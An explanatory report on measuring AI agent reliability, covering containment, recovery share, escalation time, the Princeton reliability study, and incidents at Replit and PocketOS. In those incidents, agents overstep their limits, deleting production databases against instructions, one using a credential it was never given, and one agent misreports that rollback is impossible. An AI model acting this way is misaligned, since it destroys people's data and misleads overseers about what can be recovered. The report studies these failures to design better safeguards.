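# Production-grade reliability for AI agents: containment, automatic recovery and time limits for human help

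## What a reliability standard for an agent must state

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change other systems. A customer-service agent might look up an order, check the refund policy and issue the refund. A coding agent might edit files, run the tests and deploy the result. Vendors call an agent "production-grade" when they consider it fit to work with real accounts and data, often without a person checking each step.

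There seems to be no agreed industry definition of "production-grade reliability". A vendor can apply the phrase to an agent that completes 95% of its tasks without describing what happens in the other 5%, which is mainly what an operator needs to know before letting the agent run overnight. Three measures describe those failures. Containment is whether the effects of a failure stay inside a boundary that the operator declared in advance. The automatic recovery share is the fraction of all failures that the system repairs correctly without a person. The escalation time budget is the longest time the operator allows from the start of a failure to its resolution by a person. A standard could be built from these measures, and most of their parts come from people who have run large computer services for decades.

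### Agents, errors and failures

A language model cannot issue a refund on its own. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a bare model has no memory between calls and no loop. It can request a tool call, but other software, called the harness, has to carry it out. The harness also stores the agent's state and applies limits. Some engineers reserve the word "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions around the model, but this report uses "harness" in the broad sense, to mean everything except the model.

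Much of an agent's reliability depends on its harness. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* says developers use the harness to restrict the model to authorised interfaces and to handle errors and timeouts in a structured way. A reliability figure therefore applies only to a specific combination of model and harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly says that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. If an operator keeps the model but gives the harness wider permissions, the old figures no longer apply.

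*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the resulting incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure occurs when the service deviates from correct service. Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, an agent that misreads 14 May as 15 May while searching for flights has made an error, but it can still avoid a failure by checking and correcting the date before it pays.

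For agents, an error is a wrong step or state during a run, which may or may not lead to a failure. A failure is a run that, without repair, would not deliver the required result or would break a rule the agent had to follow. This definition counts repaired runs as failures so that operators can calculate the share of failures a system repairs. The 2004 taxonomy does not count them, because it treats fault tolerance as a way to avoid failures, so a system that corrects itself in time has not failed. Under the definition used here, an operator has to judge which small corrections count as failures, and should write down the rule before counting.

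Some failures trigger no alert. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the systems the agent worked on. A flight-booking agent can finish by reporting that the flight is booked while the airline's database holds no reservation. Software monitoring can miss such failures too. *AI agent metrics*, AWS's documentation for Amazon's contact-centre product, defines an "invocation success" as an execution without technical failures such as timeouts, so a refund to the wrong customer would count as a success. Any count of failures that relies on error messages or the agent's own closing message will be too low, by an unknown amount.

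### What operations engineers already measure

Engineers who run online services start with a ratio, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends calculating as good events divided by all events, for example successful web requests divided by total requests. This ratio is called a service level indicator. A service level objective is a numerical target for it over a stated period, and the error budget is 100% minus the target. In Google's example, a service with a 99.9% objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it may fail on 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

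Google's engineers consider 100% reliability the wrong target, for reasons that apply fairly well to agents too. Redundant components sometimes fail together. Each extra nine of reliability takes more work to achieve and benefits users less, because they reach the service through other systems that also break. And since change is the leading cause of outages, a team that had to maintain 100% could never update anything.

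A single ratio gives every bad event the same weight, so a failed page load and a deleted customer database each count as one. This is often tolerable for a web server, because most failed requests change nothing. Agents do change things, so an operator needs a separate account of how far the effects of a failure went.

The operations vocabulary also includes durations. Time to detect runs from the start of a failure until a person or a monitor notices it. Time to recover runs until the service is correct again, but teams start measuring it at different moments. The recovery time objective (RTO), the usual term for the longest acceptable recovery, has the same ambiguity. *RTO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the limit on how long a system's components can be in the recovery phase before the organisation's mission suffers. *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*,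 from Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, instead counts the time after an outage or disruption.

The gap between these can be large. Suppose an agent starts writing wrong prices into a shop's catalogue at 09:00. A member of staff notices at 11:00, begins the recovery at 11:10 and finishes at 11:40. The recovery phase lasted 30 minutes, but customers were charged wrong prices for 2 hours and 40 minutes. The shop would meet a one-hour objective on a literal reading of NIST's wording but miss it on Virginia's. An agent's failures may look like ordinary work for hours, so recovery time should be measured from the start of the failure.

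### The three measures

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Failures whose effects all stayed inside the declared boundary | All failures, repaired or not | From the start of the failure, with no cut-off at the repair |
| Automatic recovery share (*r*) | Failures that the system repaired correctly without a person | All failures | From the start of the failure to a correct result, within a limit the operator sets |
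| Share resolved within the escalation time budget (*q*) | Failures that a person resolved within the budget | All failures that the system did not repair, noticed or unnoticed | From the start of the failure to its resolution |

The boundary in the first row could be one customer's account, a test database, or a spending cap of $50. It has to exist before the run, because an operator who sets it afterwards can always make it wide enough to include whatever damage occurred.

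The automatic recovery share resembles an older measure that Avižienis and colleagues call coverage, the probability that a fault-tolerance technique works, given that a fault or error has occurred. They attribute poor coverage either to defects in the recovery mechanism itself or to designers assuming a different set of faults from the ones that occur in operation. The second cause should make a buyer suspicious of any share that comes from a test. Testers often use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a timeout, a crash or a bad response to see how the system responds. An agent that recovers from 95% of injected timeouts may recover from a very different share of misread instructions.

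The escalation time budget in the third row is a duration, say 60 minutes, and *q* is the share of cases that met it. Escalation means handing a failure to a person with the authority and information to resolve it, so the time keeps running if the person paged lacks the password. Operators usually need to divide the budget into stages, for instance 10 minutes to detect the failure, 5 to reach somebody, 15 for that person to understand what the agent did and 30 to fix it. If detection alone takes two hours, the case misses the budget however well people handle the later stages.

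### Retry, rollback and compensation

Systems repair failures in a few standard ways, which differ in what they leave behind.

A retry repeats a step that seems to have failed. Redialling a dropped phone call is usually harmless, but repeating a bank transfer can send the money twice, because the first attempt may have gone through before the connection failed. Engineers guard against this with an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the receiving server recognise a repeat and carry it out only once.

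Rollback restores an earlier saved state. Someone who ruins a document at noon can reopen last night's version but has to redo the morning's work. Agent harnesses can lose work in the same way. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes how one harness recovers when the isolated environment in which an agent works disappears. The harness treats the interrupted turn as failed unless the developer has switched on a retry. It restores the files from a snapshot, so edits made since the last snapshot can be lost.

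Compensation is for actions that nobody can take back. A shop that has charged a card twice cannot make the second charge not have happened; it can issue a refund. The customer ends up with the right balance, perhaps a few days later and perhaps with an overdraft fee from the days between. (Avižienis and colleagues use "compensation" in another sense, for masking an error with redundant parts. Here it always means a new action that offsets an earlier one.)

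A repair counts toward the recovery share only if the final result is correct. A retry that ends without an error message but leaves two charges on the card is a second failure.

### "Contained" and "resolved" in customer support

The largest existing body of agent statistics comes from customer support, where the term "containment" can be misleading. It usually means that the customer never reached a human member of staff. *Chatbot containment rate*, a glossary entry from the support-agent vendor Decagon, includes sessions that end without a request for a transfer. Amazon's contact-centre documentation also groups containment with deflection, and its sample question for the topic is what percentage of contacts ended in a resolution without a live representative. By this definition, an agent could cancel the wrong subscription and the session would still count as contained, provided the customer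 did not ask for a person.

A standard must define "resolution" with the same care. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its support agent, Fin, so the definition affects how much Intercom can bill. Intercom's *Fin pricing* describes two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the customer writes something like "that helped" after Fin's last answer. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours without a reply is enough. According to the page's list of common questions, Intercom also bills for an assumed resolution when a customer is frustrated with the answer and just leaves.

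Suppose a customer asks why a shop charged her card twice. Fin replies with an article about how long pending charges take to clear. She has already read it, so she closes the chat and calls her bank. A day later, the shop's records show the conversation as resolved.

Intercom has built in some corrections. It does not count a greeting as an answer, or count a conversation as resolved if Fin asked a clarifying question and the customer did not reply. It does not charge if Fin detects frustration and hands the customer to a person. If the customer comes back to the same conversation, even in a later billing period, Intercom deducts the resolution. This last rule would not cover the woman who rang her bank. A user on Intercom's forum wrote in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that someone who gives up on Fin and sends an email three days later has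 not returned to the same thread. That is one user's reading, but it fits the published wording.

A human stepping in does not necessarily change the count either. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom's staff withdrew an earlier statement that a colleague's reply after Fin's answer would cancel the resolution. The resolution depends on whether the customer asks for further help. Even a request for help may not cancel it, according to Sher in the Intercom help page *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. If the business has switched on a setting that collects information before a handover, and the customer asks for a person but stops replying without supplying that information, Intercom still records a resolution.

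Counting silence as a resolution is defensible as a pricing rule, since silence often means that the answer worked and no vendor can interview every customer. It is seriously flawed as a measure of reliability, because an unnoticed failure also produces silence. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires explicit confirmation, from a "soft" one, where the customer just leaves. A buyer who wants a recovery share should ask for the hard figure separately and for some check of the soft cases.

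Other vendors distinguish more clearly between whether a human became involved and whether the customer's issue was resolved. AWS reports a handoff rate alongside a goal success rate, for which a language model reviews the whole conversation and judges whether the agent met the customer's objective accurately and completely. The model can also be wrong, but it is judging the right thing. Google Cloud classifies conversations as abandoned, partially resolved, escalated, successfully resolved or unknown. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the watchdog for American taxpayers, has similarly asked that the tax authority's telephone statistics capture whether the taxpayer's issue was settled, not merely whether the taxpayer reached an agent or a bot.

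### Two agents with the same success rate

Two hypothetical agents each attempt 1,000 tasks and fail on 50. (The Princeton study in the next section separately measures whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task.) Both have a 95% success rate before any repair, but they differ in what happens after the failures.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 |
| Correct repair by the system | 45 | 10 |
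| Resolution by a person, in time | 4 | 15 |
| Resolution by a person, late | 1 | 15 |
| Unnoticed | 0 | 10 |

Say that a task falls outside the standard if it fails and neither the system nor a person puts it right in time. Let *f* be the failure rate. The system repairs a share *r* of the failures, so the share of all tasks that still need a person is *f*(1 − *r*). People resolve a share *q* of these in time. The tasks outside the standard are what remains:

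share outside the standard = *f*(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

For Agent A, *f* is 0.05, *r* is 45/50 or 0.9, and *q* is 4/5 or 0.8. The product is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the one late case. For Agent B, *f* is also 0.05, but *r* is 10/50 or 0.2. People resolve 15 of the remaining 40 failures in time, so *q* is 15/40 or 0.375. The product is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.025, or 2.5%, which is the 15 late cases plus the 10 that nobody noticed. The two agents have the same average, but B leaves 25 times as many tasks in a bad state.

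The formula does not assume that the system's repairs and the human ones are independent, because *q* covers only the failures that the system did not repair. For the same reason, an operator cannot use one agent's *q* for another. Better automatic recovery probably removes the easy failures first and leaves people with the hard ones, so *q* may fall as *r* rises. Agent A's *q* is also based on only five cases, so one more late answer would lower it from 80% to 60%.

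B's ten unnoticed failures are the easiest to leave out of the count. If its operator counts only the failures that somebody saw, *f* drops to 0.04, *r* rises to 10/40 and *q* to 15/30, and the result is 1.5% instead of 2.5%, although the agent is no better. The support-centre sense of resolution would make B look even better. People dealt with 30 of its tasks, so 97% involved no human, and that 97% includes all ten unnoticed failures.

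An operator can also inflate *r* without making the agent more reliable. Suppose Agent A's operator logs 450 trivial slips, such as mistyped file names that the agent corrected on the next line, as repaired failures in 450 otherwise successful tasks. The recovery share rises from 90% to 99%, but *f* also rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 is still 0.001. This is a good reason to distrust a recovery share reported without a failure rate.

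The formula does not include containment, so an operator has to judge it separately for every failure, including the repaired ones. Suppose the declared boundary for Agent A is the account of the customer who wrote in. In one of its 45 repaired failures, the agent emails that customer's home address to a stranger. The harness detects the wrong recipient and resends the message to the right person. The repair counts towards *r*, but the stranger still has the address.

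If three of A's 50 failures crossed the boundary in such a way, its containment is 47/50, or 94%. Three or four tasks would then fail a standard that requires both containment and timely repair, depending on whether the late case is one of the three. That is 0.3% or 0.4% of all tasks, compared with 0.1% from the formula alone. To find those cases, somebody has to inspect the 45 runs that ended well, which a busy team has the least reason to open.

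## Average success and repeated-run reliability in the Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents behave when they attempt the same task several times and when conditions around them change. The Princeton University team evaluated 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using twelve metrics that cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The team found that the models' accuracy (their average success rate) rose steadily over those two years, while their reliability improved only slightly.

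Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how repeatable their results are. An agent with 90% accuracy might complete nine of ten kinds of task every time and always fail on the tenth, so the operator can avoid assigning it the tenth. Or it might fail one time in ten on every kind of task, so the operator can't know in advance which runs to check.

### Two benchmarks and several runs per task

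GAIA is a set of questions that a general assistant should be able to answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The Princeton team used 165 of them, at three levels of difficulty. Each has one short correct answer, so the agent's answer is either right or wrong.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated airline passenger, looks up bookings, and issues refunds or changes flights under a written policy. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends in the correct state. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

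In the study, each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in their output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Further runs used reworded instructions, reformatted data or injected faults. The researchers warn that a zero temperature may overstate reliability, because some agents need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy. They also used only one harness per benchmark.

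The Princeton team had to repair the test harness. According to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the agent had access to a file containing the correct GAIA answers and in many cases found a copy of them online, so the team blocked both routes. The team also found that a missing software import had made the agent fail every GAIA task with an Excel file.

### Outcome consistency

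Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*. Its results vary most when *p* is 0.5, and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is then 0.25. Outcome consistency divides the actual variance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

outcome consistency = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

The study estimates *p* from the repeated runs of each task and averages the scores across tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task nine times in ten scores 0.8², or 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

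The formula treats success and failure alike, so a high consistency score is not by itself a reason to choose an agent. An agent that succeeds one time in ten also scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores a perfect 1. The missing import would therefore have raised consistency on the Excel tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 20.5% accuracy and 0.76 outcome consistency for that model, the oldest in the study. On GAIA, Princeton's *Benchmark* gives Claude 3 Haiku 12.9% accuracy and 0.84 consistency, compared with 62.8% and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, which is more than two years newer.

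Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. This may be true, but there are also more tasks that smaller models fail on every run, and this consistent failure would explain at least part of the pattern.

Using few runs per task also inflates the score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it will sometimes get the same result on every run by luck, so its average score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. The paper specifies five runs per task, but Princeton's published τ-bench scores seem to come from three. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs for each of the 26 tasks. No whole number of successes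 in 130 runs, or five per task, rounds to 79.5%.

The study's scores differ between versions, so the version matters when quoting them. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, whether the agent had succeeded in two runs out of five or four. Four readers spotted the mistake independently, and Princeton has since corrected the scores.

### Success on every attempt

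Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, so it does not reward consistent failure. Yao and colleagues used it in the original τ-bench paper. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k is *p* to the power *k*. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

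The similar-looking metric pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is 99.999999%. This is a reasonable measure for a programmer who can test eight versions of the code and keep one that works. It is of little use to an airline issuing refunds, because the airline can't make eight attempts and keep only the correct one.

An operator cannot calculate pass^k from average accuracy alone, because two agents with 90% accuracy can have different pass^k scores. An agent that always completes nine kinds of task out of ten and always fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 0.90, while one that fails one time in ten on every kind of task has a pass^8 of 0.43.

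The published τ-bench scores are detailed enough to estimate pass^3 if each task was run three times. On that assumption, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for consistency, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 means that 21 of the 26 tasks had the same result every time. To reach 62 total successes, the agent must have succeeded on all three runs of 18 or 19 of those tasks. The same calculation works for Claude 3 Haiku and for the scores in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

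| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with three successes in three runs (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency varies little across the three models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ by a single task, which could easily be chance. Yet the number of tasks an operator could have relied on rises from at most three to at least 18. Haiku's outcomes are about as repeatable as GPT-5.5's, but most of the outcomes Haiku repeats are failures.

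The success rate an evaluator requires can also greatly change the reported result. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long. METR has since revised its tasks and method, so its current values differ.

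Even an 80% success rate is low for an agent that works unattended, since one in five tasks of that length would fail. A 27-minute horizon also doesn't mean that an operator can leave the agent alone for 27 minutes. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) note in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* that METR itself cautions against reading its horizons as independent operating time and finds lower performance on less structured tasks. Salman and colleagues use "reliability" only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions, which seems a sensible rule for vendors too.

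### Robustness to injected faults

Fault robustness is the agent's accuracy with injected faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 76 when some of its tool calls fail, it scores 76/80, or 0.95. The division is meant to keep the agent's general competence out of the score.

Most models score close to 1 for handling technical faults, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku all score 1.00 on τ-bench. Rewording the instructions, with typos and abbreviations like those real customers use, often hurts performance more than faults do. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.97 for faults but only 0.69 for reworded prompts, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but struggle with changes in phrasing.

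Another possible explanation is that the fault test was mild. The software that injects faults selects 20% of tool calls, mostly for timeouts, server errors and rate limits. But in the published pseudocode, it then retries each selected call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105, so the software would recover from about 90% of the faults itself. Only about 2% of all calls would return a fault to the agent, and an agent that makes ten calls per run would see a fault in roughly a fifth of its runs.

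The pseudocode also leaves out the most dangerous kind of timeout, in which the action goes through before the connection fails. When a fault it simulates persists, the requested action never takes place, so the agent can safely try again. An agent could therefore score 1.00 on this test without knowing how to avoid issuing a duplicate refund.

Two agents can have the same fault robustness score but recover from very different shares of the faults they meet. In the example above, faults made the agent fail four of the 80 tasks it would otherwise have completed, for a score of 0.95. If 20 of those 80 tasks had a fault, the agent recovered on 16 of them, or 80%. If only five did, it recovered on one, or 20%.

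### Confidence as a warning signal

An agent that can detect when it has probably failed could ask for help, so fewer failures would go unnoticed. The Princeton team tested this ability by asking each agent, once it had finished, to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The study groups tasks by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and succeeds on 54, and reports 80% confidence on another 40 and succeeds on 20. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.12, and calibration is 0.88.

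Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but an operator can't use it to decide which runs to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings don't distinguish failures from successes. The study therefore also measures discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average.

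Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average accuracy in the Princeton study, at 80%. Its calibration on τ-bench is a respectable 0.81, but its discrimination is only 0.52, so an operator who sent its least confident runs to a person would catch barely more failures than by picking runs at random. GPT-5.5 has better discrimination, at 0.72. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably and has even worsened in some of the newest models. For now, an escalation rule that relies on an agent's own confidence needs testing with the particular model and work.

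### The safety score

For safety, a language model (GPT-4o) read the record of each run and checked it against a list of rules. On τ-bench these covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and exceptions to policy, among others. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity, despite its name, is higher when violations are milder: it is 1 minus the average severity of the violating tasks, where each task counts at the weight of its worst violation, 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score combines the two:

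safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

In the Princeton study, GPT-5.5 has a compliance of 0.936 and a harm severity of 0.40 on τ-bench, which makes its safety score 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. Despite this high score, at least one of its violations must have been in the high category, because their average severity was 0.6, which is above the weight for a medium violation. An operator would want to read the transcript of that violation before looking at the averages.

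The Princeton study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and treats it as a separate hard constraint. Violations are rare but some are very costly, so averaging them with other metrics would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Among other incidents, the study cites a Replit agent that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

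This is the right decision, but it only partly solves the problem because the safety score is itself an average. An agent with a high-severity violation on 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a low-severity violation on 4%. The judge's instructions also place exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale and call it "high", but the conversion to weights counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. The study acknowledges that using a language model as judge introduces its own reliability problems.

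### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. According to Princeton, the 15 models' accuracy across both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These two ranges are not directly comparable. Claude 3 Haiku fails five out of six tasks but still has a reliability of 0.69, because it fails consistently and injected faults can hardly make it worse. Since an agent that fails this often already scores 0.69, the scale leaves little room for improvement.

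The predictability part of the overall score also rises almost automatically with accuracy. It uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.67 with GPT-5.2's accuracy on τ-bench and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's. The models' actual scores are 0.70 and 0.84. Overall reliability rises from 0.81 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Predictability accounts for nearly two-thirds of that gain, so much of it may simply reflect higher accuracy.

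These two problems have opposite effects. Scoring consistent failure as reliable understates the progress an operator would experience, while the Brier score counts some accuracy gains as reliability gains. The GAIA results probably best support the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. On that benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 24 percentage points in accuracy but only from 0.78 to 0.82 in reliability, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The gains are larger on τ-bench, where a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence because there are only 26 tasks.

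The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 when it published its final results. It is not yet known whether later models behave more consistently.

### Repairs, time and people

The study is less useful for estimating the automatic recovery share than its fault tests might suggest. If an agent makes a serious mistake and corrects it before the run ends, the benchmark records a success. The benchmark failure rate is therefore *f*(1 − *r*), the share of tasks that still need a person after any repairs. GPT-5.5's 20.5% failure rate on τ-bench could come from an agent that fails on 20.5% of tasks and repairs none, or from one that fails on 41% and repairs half. Those agents would carry different risks, because each failure could let something escape the containment boundary before the agent repairs it.

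No metric covers the time to repair a failure either. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it on the grounds that it depends on the infrastructure that runs the agent rather than on the agent's behaviour. They leave rollback, recovery and handoff to people for future research. Nobody takes over a failed run in these tests, so the tests provide no data on how many failures people would resolve or how quickly.

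The transcripts may contain some of the missing information. Under the instructions for rating severity, the judge must note whether the agent recovered from an error. Counting those notes would be a first step toward measuring how often agents recover, but none of the twelve metrics uses them.

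## Containment when coding agents deleted production databases

The Princeton tests provide little evidence about containment, because an agent in a simulated airline can't damage anything outside the simulation. Two incidents in which agents deleted live company databases provide better evidence. Replit's coding agent deleted one in July 2025, and an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted another, along with its backups, in April 2026. Both agents had been given written instructions that should have prevented the deletion, but nothing outside the model blocked it.

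### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts when he ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing further. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent deleted the production (live) database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported from Lemkin's screenshots that the agent also had a standing instruction to show every proposed change before making it.

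Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data while working "in development" and that this should never be possible. At the time, Replit did not automatically separate development databases from production ones, so an agent with permission to change development data could also change production data.

Neither the duration of the deletion nor the time Lemkin took to notice it seems to be public. He found the damage when he returned to the project, according to a press report quoted in the Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

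When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it could not roll back the database because it had destroyed every version. That was false. "The rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) credits Lemkin with restoring the data, while the report in the Spanish blog credits Replit. Both may mean that Lemkin used Replit's rollback function.

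### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

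To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, which is a password that one program uses to access another. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes. The volume turned out to hold the production database. A single request erased the database in nine seconds, along with the backups Railway stored in the same volume.

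Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could reach. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

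In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says some tokens work only in one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's was the broadest kind, but he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that all recent backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway's account of the backups is probably more accurate because Crane wrote before the recovery, although Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

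Lemkin and Crane both had wrong information about what they could recover. Lemkin's came from the agent that had deleted his database. But according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. An operator should rehearse a restore before anything goes wrong, and should not ask the agent whether one is possible.

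### Instructions to the model and limits outside it

An instruction is text that the model receives with the rest of its input and usually follows. An enforced limit is a check in other software, such as a database that rejects deletion requests from a particular account. The check works the same way whatever the model writes. Lemkin's code freeze and the safety rules in Crane's project were both instructions. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing".

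Instructions failed to stop the agent in both incidents, and most enforced limits were missing. Replit had no barrier between the agent and the live data. Railway's API, which programs use to send it requests, carried out any request with a valid token. Railway's one relevant limit was a 48-hour delay before it erased the data from a volume deleted in the dashboard. The agent used the API, which had no such delay.

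Better-worded instructions would not have reliably prevented these deletions. The rule in the PocketOS agent's reply to Crane forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule does not literally cover deleting a cloud volume. The rule's intention is obvious to a person, but nobody can list every destructive action in advance. Lemkin's agent deleted the database even though his freeze had no such gap.

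Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and he treats its list of broken rules as a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it afterwards, on request. The Replit agent's false statement about rollback shows how wrong an agent's account can be. The token's broad permissions and the lack of a delay before deletion are much better evidence, because Crane and Railway agree on both.

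Cursor's *Auto review* describes a safeguard that is harder to categorize, a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions. The classifier is separate from the agent, but it can allow an action one time and block the same action another time. Cursor's engineers looked for cases that it might allow six times out of ten and block the other four. An operator can use a classifier like this as a limit but should measure its error rate.

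### Which limits would have held

Narrow credentials are the most direct protection. A token that worked only in staging would have confined the PocketOS agent to test data. But restricting a token to one environment isn't always enough. If Crane needed his to manage the domains of live services, a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. He needed a token that could only change domains. The agent also used a token that nobody had given it, so an operator has to check every credential the agent can read on the machine.

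Separate test and production systems would probably have protected Lemkin. Replit began separating them within days. According to Replit's *Development and production*, a published app now has its own production database, separate from the one the editor uses. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but it didn't help because the token worked in both staging and production.

Delayed deletion would have saved PocketOS's data even with the overbroad token. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API requests as well. Since Crane noticed within ten minutes, he would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel the deletion. The delay is less useful if nobody notices for a week, or if the agent overwrites records instead of deleting them. The agent's token must also lack permission to shorten the delay.

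Backups protect data only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them, and only up to the time of the latest copy. The backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old. Replit's *Data recovery* describes daily snapshots alongside point-in-time recovery, which allows restoring to many more moments.

A rate limit, whose absence Crane lists among Railway's failures, would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent needed only one request. Rate and spending caps suit agents whose individual actions can each do little damage, such as a support agent that issues refunds.

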